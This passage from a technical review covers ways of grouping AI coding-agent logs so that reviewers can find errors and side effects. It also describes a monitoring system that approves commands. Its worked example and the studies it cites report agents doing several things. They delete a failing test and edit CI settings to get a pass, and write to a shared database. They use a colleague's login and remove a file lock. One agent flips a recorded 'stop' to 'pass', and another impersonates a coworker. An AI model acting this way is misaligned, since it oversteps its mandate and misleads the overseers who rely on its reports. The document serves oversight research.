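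The last row shows why a good score doesn't mean that the groups help reviewers. The reference scores a perfect 0 against itself, even though it puts the edit to ci.yml and the deleted test into blocks labelled "Get the last test to pass". Giving each of those steps its own group would make both side effects much easier to find but worsen the score. WindowDiff weights all boundaries equally, whereas the boundaries around step 14 matter far more to a reviewer than the one between steps 17 and 18.

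WindowDiff also ignores labels and whether two separate blocks serve the same subgoal. A display that links steps 6–7 with steps 11–13 gets the same score as one that presents them as unrelated. The reference is only one person's division, and another careful reader might put step 11 in its own group. To find out whether a grouping helps, researchers have to give people runs with known errors and side effects and count how many they find.

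## Grouping steps by file or external system

Grouping by resource collects the steps that read or changed the same file, database, account, service or machine, and labels them with the name of that resource. This makes a change to a shared settings file hard to overlook. The software doesn't have to guess what the agent was trying to achieve, but it needs to find out what each step touched, and that information is often missing from the log.

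### Finding what a step touched

The tool call is the easiest place to find which resource a step used. When an agent uses a file editor, the arguments contain the path and the new text, so a program can read the resource straight from the log. This is harder with shell commands, which the agent writes as text for the operating system to run. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a command that clears old build files and recompiles a program. The command looks the same in the logs of two projects, but it deletes a folder of temporary files in one and the source code and version history in the other, because the second project's build instructions define "clean" differently.

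A system-call trace shows more, because programs have to ask the operating system to open files, start other programs or connect to other machines, and a tool such as strace records these requests. Software can also compare the system before and after a step and list the differences, but each method misses something.

| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool arguments | Resources named in the call | Anything a command does without naming it |
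| System-call trace | Files opened, programs started, connections attempted | What another machine did with a request |
| Comparison before and after | Differences in the places it covers | Reads, changes undone in between, places it doesn't cover |

Identifying the resources used in the importer run takes all three methods. Step 6 names parser.py in its arguments. Step 11 names a package but not the lockfile, so only a trace or a comparison would show that it changed the lockfile. Step 16 runs the importer with a command that might not mention the staging database. If the database is on another machine, a trace would show a connection to it, but only a comparison of the tables would show 40 new rows.

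A single comparison at the end of the run shows what changed but not which step changed it, so software has to compare after every step that might have an effect. This is practical for files. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the snapshot, the trace and two scans of the workspace added about half a second per command, or under two minutes for 200 commands. Copying a large shared database that often would be far less practical.

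### The importer run by resource

A list of the resources an agent used is more useful if it separates reading, changing, deleting and sending. Reading seldom does harm unless the file holds a password or other secret. Changes can often be reversed, and so can deletions if a copy exists. Sending can't be undone once the information has arrived.

The table assigns each step to at most one resource, the one it mainly used.

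| Resource | Read | Changed | Deleted | Sent to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bug report | 1 | – | – | – |
| parser.py | 3 | 6, 12 | – | – |
| Test file | 4 | 14 | – | – |
| Staging database | 8, 17 | 16 | – | – |
| ci.yml | – | 9 | – | – |
| Lockfile | – | 11 | – | – |
| Changelog | – | 18 | – | – |
| Remote repository | – | – | – | 19 |

Thirteen steps fall under eight resources. The other seven (the code search, the five test runs and the final report) fall under none.

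Only eight steps changed or sent anything, so a reviewer looking for side effects can start with those. Step 9 is easy to spot because ci.yml has its own row and the task gave no reason to touch it. Step 16 is also easy to spot for the same reason, since a program repair shouldn't normally write to a shared database. Step 14 takes slightly more work because the agent removed one test but kept the file, which left the "Deleted" column empty. The reviewer has to see the removed lines to know what happened. A label such as "Test file: 14 lines removed, none added" would be enough of a warning.

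The originating error, the edit to parser.py at step 6, doesn't stand out because any reviewer would expect such an edit in a task about a bug in that file. The parser.py group puts this edit beside the later one at step 12, which makes the code easier to check, but nothing in the group shows that the invoices put the month first. The failing test that depends on a month-first date is at step 13, among the steps with no resource.

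### Steps that belong in several groups

The table simplifies step 19, which committed and pushed five files. If the display also lists the step under those five files, the run has 18 entries. The five test runs also read parser.py and the test file, so listing each test run under both files adds ten entries, for a total of 28. The number of entries is the sum of r(s) over all steps, where r(s) is the number of resources listed for step s.

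Researchers in process mining, who reconstruct how organisations work from the records in their software, faced this problem with business data. Their older methods require every event to belong to one case, such as one customer order. Real events often involve several orders, items and invoices, so analysts had to choose one type of object and "flatten" the log around it. *Advancements and Challenges in Object-Centric Process Mining* (2023) credits a 2019 paper by Wil van der Aalst with naming three problems that flattening causes: deficiency, convergence and divergence.

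Deficiency means that events with no object of the chosen type disappear. In the importer run, this would happen to every step with r(s) = 0, so a display without a group for those steps would lose all the test results. Convergence means that an event with several objects of that type appears several times, as happens when r(s) is 2 or more. *Discovering Object-Centric Petri Nets* (2020) shows both in an extract of eight events. Flattening by order leaves four events, while flattening by item produces 20.

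Repeated entries distort counts. *IBM Multilevel Process Mining vs de facto Object-Centric Process Mining approaches* (2025) describes a payment that covers several invoices and so looks like several payments. *Removing Operational Friction Using Process Mining* (2021) points out that totals of time or cost can mislead even more. If a display listed the package installation under both the lockfile and the folder of installed packages, the installation would appear to take 22 minutes instead of 11.

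Divergence, where events that share the chosen object look related even though they concern different things, is harder to notice. In the IBM comparison's example, one purchase order needs several pickups and deliveries. Grouping by order loses the link between each pickup and its delivery, so it can look as if someone made the same delivery twice. Similarly, the two edits in the parser.py group could look like repeated attempts at the same lines even if they changed different functions. Steps 8 and 17 both read the staging database, but step 8 read old rows and step 17 read the new ones.

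A newer file format, the Object-Centric Event Log (OCEL), avoids the duplicates by storing each event once and linking it to every object it involves. Step 19 would be one event with six links. According to *Towards a Simple and Extensible Standard for Object-Centric Event Data (OCED)* (2024), the first version appeared in 2020 and the second in 2023. The second version can also record how objects change and how they relate to one another, according to *OCEL (Object-Centric Event Log) 2.0 Specification* (Berti, Koren and colleagues, 2024). It also adds qualifiers to the links between events and objects (Koren, Adams and colleagues, *OCEL 2.0 Resources*, 2024). For an agent run, a qualifier could record whether a step read a file, changed it or sent it.

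This solves the problem in the stored data, but a display that lists steps under each resource will still repeat some of them. The display can mark the repeats and count each step only once in its totals. Some repeats are useful to reviewers. With the test runs included, the parser.py group shows a failed test at step 13 and a pass at step 15, with no edit to parser.py in between, so a reviewer will want to know what else made the test pass.

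### Net changes and changes later undone

The net change to a resource is the difference between its state before the run and its state after the last step. An intermediate change is the difference made by a single step. Steps 6 and 12 each make an intermediate change to parser.py, and the net change is their combined effect. Looking at the net change is the quickest way to read the result, but it doesn't show which step wrote which line.

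An agent can change a resource many times and still leave it as it was at the start. Whether the intermediate changes matter depends on who could see the resource in the meantime. If the agent had restored ci.yml before the push at step 19, no other team would have been affected. If it had deleted the 40 database rows after step 17, the table might look untouched at the end, but a report that a colleague ran in the meantime would have included them.

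Accounts can cause the same problem. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, describe an agent whose login failed in a simulated coding session. It switched to a colleague's account, opened a request to merge its code, and switched back. The account settings were the same before and after, but the request was under the colleague's name.

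A display meant to show side effects should therefore keep undone changes and mark them as undone. Hiding them makes sense for private scratch files, but not for anything other people or programs could have read.

### How an effects report is built

Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that describes a shell command's actions briefly enough to read before the command takes effect. Caper has to turn thousands of low-level events into a short list of resources, which is the same problem that arises in reviewing finished runs, though it wasn't designed for that.

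The agent works in a container, an isolated environment with its own file system and, here, no network access. When the agent proposes a command, Caper saves a snapshot, runs the command under strace and holds back the output. It then:

- subtracts the routine file accesses that the shell and the tracer make on their own;
- writes a short record for each lasting file change, connection attempt and piece of visible output, and includes the changed lines of small text files;
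- adds to output and network records the files that the same process had read earlier;
- records any successful read of a file that holds passwords or keys, even if nothing happened afterwards;
- merges repeated events that have the same resource and the same operation.

A process may read a file and then send something unrelated, so the link between a read and a later output is only circumstantial. The report therefore gives the basis for the link. Such links would be less informative for long-running processes, which is also a problem in intrusion investigation.

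Caper's reports have a target length of 4 KiB (about 4,000 characters) and a hard limit of 8 KiB. If a report is too long, Caper first groups the source files by folder, then replaces them with counts, and finally summarises the file changes. It always keeps some information, including whether the command finished and how many events of each kind the report omits, so a reader can tell whether nothing happened or events were left out for lack of room.

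In one example, an agent ran a script that was supposed to check a project's dependencies. The trace was 165 KB. The 3.4 KB report listed that the script had read a credentials file, produced output, tried to reach the network and changed no files. A separate language model, the approver, compares each report with the user's request and allows or blocks the command, and it blocked this one. After a block, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

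### What the evaluation found

Wu and colleagues tested Caper on two sets of tasks. The first has 682 tasks from SABER in which a legitimate request can lead to harm, such as a leaked password. They built the second, YoloFS-Ext, from an earlier benchmark. It has 102 tasks in which a tool does what the user asked but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. Each of these has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

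On SABER, 6.7% of tasks ended in harm with Caper, compared with 19.7% without approval and 14.8% to 21.2% with six existing systems. Caper also left more work unfinished, so safe completions fell from 57.4% without approval to 48.6%. These figures use the team's corrected version of SABER's scoring rules, but Caper also had the lowest harm rate under the original rules, at 9.0%. On YoloFS-Ext, harm fell from 71.6% to 7.8%, and safe completions rose from 17.6% to 60.8%.

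The most useful results for a grouping tool come from varying what the approver could see on YoloFS-Ext.

| Information given to the approver | Dangerous tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Command only | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |
| The same, without the changed lines | 13.7% | 2.9% |
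| Command and observed effects | 1.0% | 0.0% |

Without observed effects, the approver could prevent harm only by also blocking many harmless commands. Predicted effects reduced the harm further but didn't help the approver recognise the safe twins. Observed effects did help it recognise them, which supports recording what a step touched rather than having a model infer it from the command.

Among the tasks where a tool overwrote a file, ten ended in harm without the changed lines and three with them. The lines made little difference in the deletion tasks. A missing file is obvious from a list of names, but an overwritten file shows up only as a change in size. The test deleted at step 14 would also show up only as a change to a file, so the resource label "test file changed" would probably not be enough on its own.

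Surprisingly, the approver did best without seeing the request, as the last row of the table shows. This is probably because every task involves destroying a file that the request doesn't name. In other tasks, the user may want the same deletion, and an approver would need to see the request to know that.

Who saw the effects also mattered. YoloFS, one of the six existing systems, shows the agent a summary of its own changes and leaves the agent to undo them. In 36 of the 102 dangerous runs, the agent undid nothing, and 33 of those runs ended in harm.

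These results are limited evidence about reviewers because the approver was a language model judging one command at a time, and each system ran each task only once. With the effects report, a weaker approver model blocked far fewer safe twins, but harm rose from 25.5% to 33.3%. Even an accurate list of effects helps prevent harm only if the reader can recognise which effects are harmful.

### How often agents make unrequested changes

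*SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) measured such changes in a benchmark of about 7,400 coding tasks. For most of the file measures, it compared the project before and after the run. It didn't count temporary files that the agent removed before finishing, so its figures for created files describe net changes. A language model judged from the logs whether the agent had changed its environment unnecessarily, for instance by installing packages. Its judgments matched those of human annotators on 92.5% of a sample.

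The table gives the lowest and highest rates among ten combinations of an agent program and a language model.

| Unrequested change | Writing code | Managing files | Running or testing code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File created | 0–10.3% | 0–6.5% | 2.5–79.0% |
| File updated | 0–3.2% | 0–21.5% | 0–30.0% |
| File deleted | 0–0.5% | 3.5–24.0% | 0–3.5% |
| Environment changed | 0–10.0% | 1.0–15.5% | 0.5–53.0% |

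The rates depend heavily on the task. Agents created extra files mostly when asked to run or test a function. Many of these were test or draft scripts that the agents left behind, which is untidy but rarely dangerous. Most unrequested deletions happened in the file tasks, where agents sometimes removed the wrong file because they hadn't checked which other files depended on it.

The rate of unnecessary changes also depended on the agent program. When running or testing code, one program changed the environment unnecessarily in 53.0% of cases and another in 5.0%, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash. Do and colleagues attribute part of the first program's problems to a file tool that allows writing even when the task only requires reading. The models date from 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for newer ones. The tasks are also much smaller than a run of several hundred steps.

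### Listing out-of-scope actions

A list of changed resources doesn't show which changes went beyond the request. Lim and Neo had a language model make that judgment. They cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a second model continue each one by playing the user and inventing the tool results. Three agent models each went through three scenarios, which produced 900 continuations.

The judge must list every action and important assumption in the continuation and label each with a type, such as requested work, necessary side work, expansion of scope or destructive shortcut. The judge also notes whether the agent told the user, how easily someone could reverse the action, and which system it touched. It then gives two scores from 1 to 10, one for how far the agent exceeded its mandate and one for the consequences.

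An action's score on the consequence scale depends largely on the resource it affects. Edits to local, version-controlled files score 2. Deleting failing tests and committing the change scores 4, changing a team's shared test settings scores 5, and writing placeholder rows to a shared staging database scores 6. Damage to production systems and messages to outsiders score near the top. Telling the user doesn't lower the score, and undoing the action lowers it by only one point.

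In the importer run, this would rank the database rows above ci.yml, and ci.yml above the deleted test. The other score would probably reverse part of that order, because silently deleting tests to get a pass is a serious breach of the mandate under the instructions. A display sorted by resource importance would put the rows first, so a reviewer who stops early could miss the test deletion, the agent's most questionable decision.

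Most continuations contained nothing serious. The three models averaged between 1.38 and 1.53 on the broad overeagerness scale, and about seven in ten continuations got the lowest score. Behavior varied much more by scenario than by model. Agents used a colleague's login in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, but worked around a read-only file in 87 to 94. When project instructions explicitly prohibited working around the file, two of the models never did so, while Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 sessions.

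The published human check covers 30 continuations and the narrow judges, which each look for one specific behaviour, so the accuracy of the inventories is unknown. A model invented the tool results, so the inventories describe what the agent appeared to do and cannot be checked against a real system.

### Comparing declared and actual changes

If the agent declares in advance which files it will change, software can check for changes to any others. Abdo and Brom (2026) studied this in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*, using nine pieces of work they had done with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A main agent gave each task to a sub-agent with a list of files it could change. After each block of tasks, the main agent compared the sizes and modification times of all files in the project folder with those recorded at the start of the round. An undeclared change was supposed to stop the work.

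The main agent reported undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. Six came from a cloud-sync program unrelated to the agents. Three came from the main agent, which had changed files at the authors' request or with their permission, and one came from a test command that rebuilt files. Only one came from a sub-agent acting on its own initiative, whose syntax check left cache files behind.

A before-and-after comparison therefore shows what changed but not what made the change. A display that assigned each difference to the nearest step would have wrongly attributed the sync program's files to the agent. The display needs a separate entry for changes that no recorded step explains.

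The true number of undeclared changes was higher than 11. Abdo and Brom found others that the main agent had recorded as acceptable. They also found that, at least three times, the agent had made a new starting list that included undeclared changes. Work stopped in only four of the 11 cases. In another, the main agent recorded a stop and seconds later ran a script to change it to a pass. The script failed only because it edited the wrong row. An agent shouldn't control the record that a reviewer uses to check its work.

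The comparison also covered the whole round at once, so it could miss a second change to a file that an earlier task had declared. It missed one of the authors' own edits to a book chapter this way. In the importer run, an agent would reasonably declare parser.py and the test file, and the check would then flag ci.yml but accept the deleted test.

Abdo and Brom designed the workflow and were its only users, and Claude Code carried out much of the analysis. The study had no comparison without the controls, so it can't show whether declaring files made the sub-agents more careful. A pilot by Qu and colleagues, which Abdo and Brom cite, suggests that stating the limits can help. In 76 paired scenarios, an agent never went beyond the request when the prompt stated what was out of scope, but did so in 17.1% of runs without that statement.

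### Errors and effects that no resource reveals

An agent can make a mistake without using an unusual file or system. Wang and colleagues studied research runs and found that groups of steps where the agent compared candidate answers or chose one were faulty far more often than groups where it searched. Grouping such a run by resource mostly produces a list of web pages the agent read, and the faulty choice may not fall under any resource.

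Indirect effects are also hard to place. The edit to ci.yml appears under ci.yml, but it affects other teams' projects after the run has ended. Caper's approver is told to look for changes that take effect at a later build or startup, but Wu and colleagues warn that someone could split a harmful change across several commands that each look harmless.

Some changes don't appear in a file's contents. In one of Lim and Neo's sessions, GPT-5.6 Terra removed a deliberate lock from a file, edited the file and never restored the lock. Comparing the file's text before and after would show the edit but not the missing lock.

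The software may not record every file or system an agent uses. The check in Abdo and Brom's study couldn't detect files outside the project folder, and only the sub-agents' own reports showed that they had written some there. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a review of 90 studies, names more complete and verifiable records as a direction for future work. Until logs improve, a display should list the folders and systems it monitored, so that a reviewer can tell whether the agent left a database alone or the database wasn't monitored.

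## Combining groupings and choosing the number of levels

Grouping by subgoal keeps most of the importer run's edits with the tests that check them, while grouping by resource makes the edit to ci.yml easy to see. A display can offer both if the software stores a subgoal and a resource with every step. The display can nest one grouping inside the other, use one for the rows of a table and the other for the columns, or show them in separate panels.

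### Nesting one grouping in another

Suppose a display lists the five subgoals, and each opens into the resources that its steps used. "Get the last test to pass" opens into ci.yml (step 9), the test file (step 14) and a group for the two test runs, which have no resource. In the reverse order, the display lists the eight resources and a group for steps without a resource, and each opens into subgoals.

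Grouping by subgoal and then by resource produces the same smallest groups as the reverse order. Each contains the steps that serve a particular subgoal and used a particular resource. The importer run has 14 of these groups. The order affects which of them appear together one level up and which labels a reviewer can read without opening a group.

When the outer groups are subgoals, "Correct the parser" contains both the wrong assumption at step 6 and the failing test at step 13, but none of the five labels mentions ci.yml. When the outer groups are resources, ci.yml is on the first screen, but the steps of "Correct the parser" are split across three places: steps 6 and 12 are under parser.py, step 11 is under the lockfile, and steps 7 and 13 are among the seven steps with no resource. A reviewer who opens parser.py sees the two edits but not the test failures that followed each one.

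Grouping by subgoal at the outermost level is probably the better default, because listing the changed resources in each group's label makes up for most of what this grouping hides. Every group that contains a change has to list the changed resource, or adding a third level will hide the change again.

Nesting also splits the inner groups. For example, step 3 reads parser.py under "Understand the bug", and steps 6 and 12 edit it under "Correct the parser". A label such as "parser.py (2 of 3 steps)" would show the reviewer that the remaining step is in another group.

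### A table of subgoals against resources

A table shows both groupings at once. Here, steps in bold changed or sent something.

| Resource | Understand the bug | Correct the parser | Get the last test to pass | Check real invoices | Deliver the repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bug report | 1 | – | – | – | – |
| parser.py | 3 | **6**, **12** | – | – | – |
| Test file | 4 | – | **14** | – | – |
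| Staging database | – | – | – | 8, **16**, 17 | – |
| ci.yml | – | – | **9** | – | – |
| Lockfile | – | **11** | – | – | – |
| Changelog | – | – | – | – | **18** |
| Remote repository | – | – | – | – | **19** |
| No resource | 2, 5 | 7, 13 | 10, 15 | – | 20 |

Excluding the last row, 10 of the 40 cells contain steps. The cell for ci.yml and "Get the last test to pass" is suspicious because editing the test settings can make the test pass without repairing anything. The changed test file in the same column is suspicious for the same reason.

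The rows are more reliable than the columns, because the subgoal of step 9 is a guess. If that subgoal were called "Update test settings", the edit in step 9 would look routine. The originating error, in step 6, still doesn't stand out, because it is in the most ordinary cell of the table.

Tables get large quickly. A table of 30 subgoals by 200 files has 6,000 cells, and a run of 500 steps that each use one file can fill at most 500 of them. Grouping the files by folder or system makes the table smaller, and using a fixed list of categories keeps it the same size for every run.

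### Failures sorted by stage and domain

In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a fixed table to study 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. Its eight rows are stages of work: setting the scope, planning, acting, interpreting results, checking, recovering, delivering and later auditing. Its six columns are domains, the parts of the system that an error affected: the model and its hardware, knowledge of the task (such as plans, evidence and memory), the interface to tools, the environment (such as files and databases), coordination between agents, and human control.

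The errors began in 15 of the 48 cells, and two cells account for more than half of the runs. In both, the error first affected knowledge of the task; it entered during planning in 24 runs and during action in 26. Across all stages, 71 errors began in knowledge of the task and only two in the environment. The 71 were typically a bad plan or a false belief about what a web page contained.

This is a problem for any table with one row per resource, because it has no row for beliefs. The day-first assumption in the importer run is also a belief, and it appears under parser.py only because the agent wrote it into that file. A table meant for tracing errors could add a row for the facts and assumptions in the agent's own text.

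Errors also spread between domains. They stayed in one domain in 10 runs, reached two in 42, and reached three or more in 43. Often, one agent sent a false belief to another, which then acted on it. A reviewer who opened only one column would usually miss part of the error's path. The symptom doesn't identify the cell where the error began either. In 44 runs, an agent wrongly approved something it had checked, and the errors behind those approvals began in eight different cells.

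All of these figures depend on annotations by Claude, with one instance annotating each run. No people annotated the same runs with the same protocol. As a partial check, 88 of the runs already had a human label for the step whose correction would have avoided the failure. Claude's choice was within one step of that label in 52 runs. It was earlier than the label in 37, which can be legitimate because the study was looking for the first deviation. None of the runs changed a shared or outside system, so the study has no evidence about side effects on such systems.

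The paper's running example, which comes from another collection, does have such side effects. An agent in a simulated company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Only two of its 98 actions changed anything outside the agent. Grouping by subgoal would put nearly the whole run under "Ask Alex Turner for the location". In a table of subgoals against resources, the list of user accounts would have its own row, where the renaming would be easy to find.

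### Linked views

Linked views give each grouping its own panel and keep the same step selected in all of them. If a reviewer selects step 9 under ci.yml, the subgoal panel highlights "Get the last test to pass" and the log scrolls to the steps around it. The reviewer can still see the steps in their original order and doesn't have to choose which grouping to nest inside the other. However, an odd combination doesn't stand out until the reviewer selects the step, and the panels have to share the screen. AgentStepper, which shows code changes beside the conversation, is a simple example.

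VibeTrace, a display for coding agents described in *From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026), combines linked views with nesting. Each user request has a tab, which contains a card for each subtask or sub-agent. Each card contains a diagram of individual actions, with arrows showing order and dependence and failed actions marked in red. Clicking a card or an action takes the reader to the matching part of the conversation.

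Twenty people who had used coding agents answered one multiple-choice question about each of ten runs, five with VibeTrace's diagrams and five with the ordinary log. They were right 95% of the time with the diagrams, taking 44 seconds per question, and 76% of the time with the log, taking 100 seconds. This is good evidence that the diagrams beat a plain log for questions about what the agent did and what went wrong. The test can't show whether the arrows, the layout or the red markings made the difference. Each run was also only part of a session.

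The red markings depend on something reporting a failure, so neither step 6 nor step 9 in the importer run would be red. One experienced user found three red actions in a long research task. The first was a rate limit with no further consequences, and the other two explained why the agent never produced the web page he had asked for.

Eight experienced users also tried the whole system. Cursor movements suggest that six spent most of their time in the diagram and two in the conversation. The users typically began with the conversation, used the overview to find the relevant stretch, and then looked at individual actions. This supports keeping the conversation available beside any grouping.

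*Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) arranges the work of research agents by dependence instead of time. The agent reports each finished subtask to a second language model, which adds it to a diagram and connects it to the earlier subtasks it relied on. If an agent tests three methods on the same prepared data, they appear as three branches from that data, whatever order they ran in. For the importer run, a correct diagram would connect the failing test at step 13 directly to both parser edits, giving a reviewer the links needed to trace the error.

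The second model sometimes gets the connections wrong. It can omit a preparatory step, or attach a new line of work to the end of the previous one, which makes independent work look sequential. Five experts examined the diagrams of seven runs and judged 120 of 125 connections correct. They rated the diagrams' usability at 4.29 out of 5, compared with 2.51 for raw dialogue, logs and code. The gap is hard to interpret because one of the seven ratings used to calculate the 2.51 is 0.8, below the scale's minimum of 1. The largest diagram had 23 subtasks and scored only 2 for usability. Graph of Trace can't yet collapse parts of a diagram, which Gao and colleagues expect to be a burden with hundreds of subtasks.

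### Several groupings of one browser log

Computer security has an older example of switching between groupings. Investigators who find a malicious file trace back to what created it, then forward to whatever else that source affected. A browser reads many pages and writes many files, so treating it as one unit in the log makes every file seem to depend on every page. Earlier systems made a separate unit for each event the browser handled, such as a mouse movement, which produced thousands of units for five minutes of browsing.

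*MPI* (Ma, Zhai and colleagues, 2017) lets a developer mark which data in a program represents a tab, a window or a website. It then adds code that records the tab, window and website each action belongs to, so an investigator can group the same activity by any of the three. Some groupings nest, such as tabs within windows, but tabs and websites don't, because one tab can visit several websites and one website can be open in several tabs.

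In the paper's example, a developer downloads a malicious program and several other files from a compromised forum. Grouping by tab spreads the downloads over several groups, while grouping by website puts them all under the forum and makes their common source obvious.

The browser has to record this information while it runs. It passes work from different tabs to shared background processes, so MPI labels each piece of work with its tab's identity at the handover. Ma and colleagues note that nobody could produce these groupings from the older, lower-level logs. Agent software could store the current subgoal and the responsible agent with each step, which is more dependable than inferring them later. Marking the right data took developers some effort, and Alhanahnah, Ma and colleagues (2022) worked on automating it in *autoMPI*.

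### How many groups to show

Fewer groups mean fewer labels to read, but more steps inside each group. Suppose a run has N steps in g equal groups, and the reviewer reads every label and then opens m groups and reads all their steps. The number of items to read is

C(g) = g + mN/g.

The first term grows with the number of groups and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative, 1 − mN/g², to zero gives

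g = √(mN),

and the cost at that point is 2√(mN). For a run of 156 steps, slightly longer than the median of 145 in LongRCA Bench, the best number of groups is about 12 if the reviewer opens one and 22 if the reviewer opens three. The costs are then about 25 and 43 items.

| Groups | Steps in each | Items read, one group opened | Items read, three groups opened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 26 | 32 | 84 |
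| 12 | 13 | 25 | 51 |
| 22 | about 7 | 29 | 43 |
| 39 | 4 | 43 | 51 |
| 78 | 2 | 80 | 84 |

Having twice or half the best number of groups raises the cost by only 25%, so a developer shouldn't split a natural group just to reach that number.

The formula assumes that a label takes as long to read as a step. Steps usually take longer, and if they take four times as long, the best number of groups doubles. The formula also assumes groups of equal size. If eleven of the twelve groups had five steps each and the last had 101, and the error was equally likely to be at any step, the reviewer would read 79 items on average instead of 25. A very large group therefore needs dividing even if the others don't. m may also rise as groups get smaller, because a cause and its effect are then more likely to be in different groups.

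The most important assumption is that the reviewer can tell from the labels which groups to open. A reviewer who can't, and who opens the twelve groups in random order until the error turns up, will open 6.5 groups on average and read about 97 items, including the labels. Reading the plain log from the beginning would take about 79, so uninformative labels are worse than none. The problem is greater when searching for side effects, because a reviewer who can't rule out any group has to open all twelve and read 168 items.

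### Adding more levels

Another level saves more reading, but the reviewer has to make another correct choice. If the reviewer opens one group at each level, and every list is equally long, a display with k levels (counting the steps as the last one) costs

k × N^(1/k)

items. For 156 steps this is about 25 with two levels, 16 with three and 14 with four. If each choice has an 80% chance of being right, the chance of reaching the error without backtracking falls from 80% to 64% and then 51%. Saving nine items is a poor return for that risk, and the fourth level saves only two more. For 1,000 steps, a third level cuts the cost from 63 items to 30, so it is easier to justify.

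Some groups can have more levels than others, and the stop rule from hierarchical task analysis can help decide which groups to divide further.

The formula counts items but doesn't account for how people search. Experiments with medical records give some idea of how they do this in practice. Like agent logs, these records are long, and hospitals can arrange them by date, by source (such as the laboratory) or by the patient's problems. Fries addressed the choice of format in *Alternatives in medical record formats* (1974). Tange and colleagues (1998) tested how quickly and completely 24 internists and 12 residents could find information in electronic records divided in different ways.

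The doctors found information 22% faster in notes divided by problem than in undivided notes. Dividing notes by organ system made the doctors 11% faster, which wasn't statistically significant, and subdividing the organ systems made them 13% slower than leaving the systems whole. None of the divisions affected how complete their answers were. The results mildly favour grouping by purpose, since problems are the closest match to subgoals, and stopping at fairly large groups. They also suggest that a better arrangement may save a reviewer time without helping them find more errors. However, the doctors were looking up answers to questions, which is easier than noticing a mistake that nobody has mentioned.

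### Checking that no step is missing

Every extra level or panel is another place where software can lose a step. The basic check is for a program to open every group, collect the step numbers and compare them with the log. For a run of N steps with groups G₁ to G_g, the set of missing steps is

{1, …, N} − (G₁ ∪ … ∪ G_g),

and it should be empty. The program should repeat the check for each nesting order and each panel, with any filters switched on, because a filter may remove a step without changing the count on the group above it.

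Repeated steps inflate a view's total, so comparing it with the run's total can hide omissions. The resource view has 18 entries because step 19 is repeated under each file it committed. A reviewer who knows that the run had 20 steps might think two were missing, when the view omits seven. The display should show "13 of 20 steps, 7 not shown". The count on each group should likewise be the number of different steps inside it, and each of those steps should appear in a smaller group. Any that don't fit can go in a group called "Other steps".

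These checks can't find steps that never reached the log. Graph of Trace builds its diagrams from the agent's own reports and instructs the agent not to report debugging, so its diagram of the importer run might omit the edit to ci.yml. A display built from such reports needs to be compared with the raw record of tool calls.

Logs can also contain entries that belong to no agent. The stage-and-domain study scanned 58 failed runs of one system, Magentic-One, and found 26 in which a content filter at the model's provider had stopped the main agent. In 25 of those, the surrounding program then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The collection's labels attribute the failure to an agent other than the main one in 21 of these 25 runs. A display that has groups only for agents must either omit such an answer or assign it to an agent that didn't write it, so the surrounding program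 needs its own group.

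## Which groupings help reviewers find errors and side effects

A display can show every step of a run and still give reviewers little help in finding the step that matters. Researchers have tested several displays by asking people to work out what went wrong in an agent's run. Most of the results favour displays with more structure than a plain log, but each of these displays also added something else, such as summaries, so the benefit can't be attributed to grouping alone. The researchers didn't count side effects in any of these experiments. The closest evidence on side effects comes from code review, where programmers check a colleague's changes before those changes become part of a product.

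### How people search a run

Sheng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DiLLS*, asked eight developers of multi-agent systems how they find out why a run failed. The developers said they start with an overview. One, who had built a system for analysing stocks, wanted to check that it gathered news, looked up past prices and then combined the two, because the individual steps make sense only if that sequence is right. All eight found it tiring to get an overview from ordinary logs, and two reconstructed the agents' plans by hand. An overview needs a small number of groups in log order, each labelled with what the agent was trying to achieve. The eight blocks by subgoal would work well for the importer run.

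The developers then try to locate the failure. One pointed out that a failed action may not matter if a later one makes up for it, so a reader has to consider all the steps that serve one purpose together. Developers also wanted to compare similar steps, which can be far apart in the log. Contiguous groups don't bring such steps together, so the reviewer needs groups that collect steps from different parts of the run, by subgoal or by resource.

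After finding a failure, the developers try to interpret it. Two of them distinguished steps the agent should never have taken from reasonable steps that went wrong. In the importer run, the edit to ci.yml is the first kind and the edit to parser.py at step 6 is the second. To tell them apart, a reviewer has to see a step's purpose and what happened just before it, which is easiest if the display links each group back to the log.

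Reviewers can also look for the last point at which the run was still going well. For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) interviewed five developers at Microsoft, who said that agents often make a sensible plan, carry out the first few steps correctly and then get stuck. The developers wanted to return to the last point of progress and try again from there. This search depends on the order of the steps, so it suits grouping by time, but it works only if the reviewer can recognise when the run started to go wrong. In the importer run, the originating error comes near the beginning of what looks like steady progress, as the test results improve from "some fail" to "one fails" to "all pass".

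Experienced developers may also start with a theory. One participant in the DiLLS experiment said he might skim the whole log and form a theory quickly, but he worried that his experience would bias him. To test a theory, a reviewer has to collect every step that bears on it. Grouping by resource would help a reviewer who suspects the date handling in the importer run, because it puts all the steps that read or changed parser.py together. Grouping by subgoal would be more useful if the reviewer suspects that the agent misunderstood the task.

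### Levels compared with a plain log

Sheng and colleagues built DiLLS for systems in which one agent plans the work and directs the others. Its top level is a table of the plans that the system tried. Each plan contains actions, such as reading a document, which are close to subgoals. Each action is marked as completed, failed or not started. Opening an action shows its operations, with a short summary of each result, and opening an operation shows the raw log. DiLLS also divides each action's operations into contiguous stretches with and without progress.

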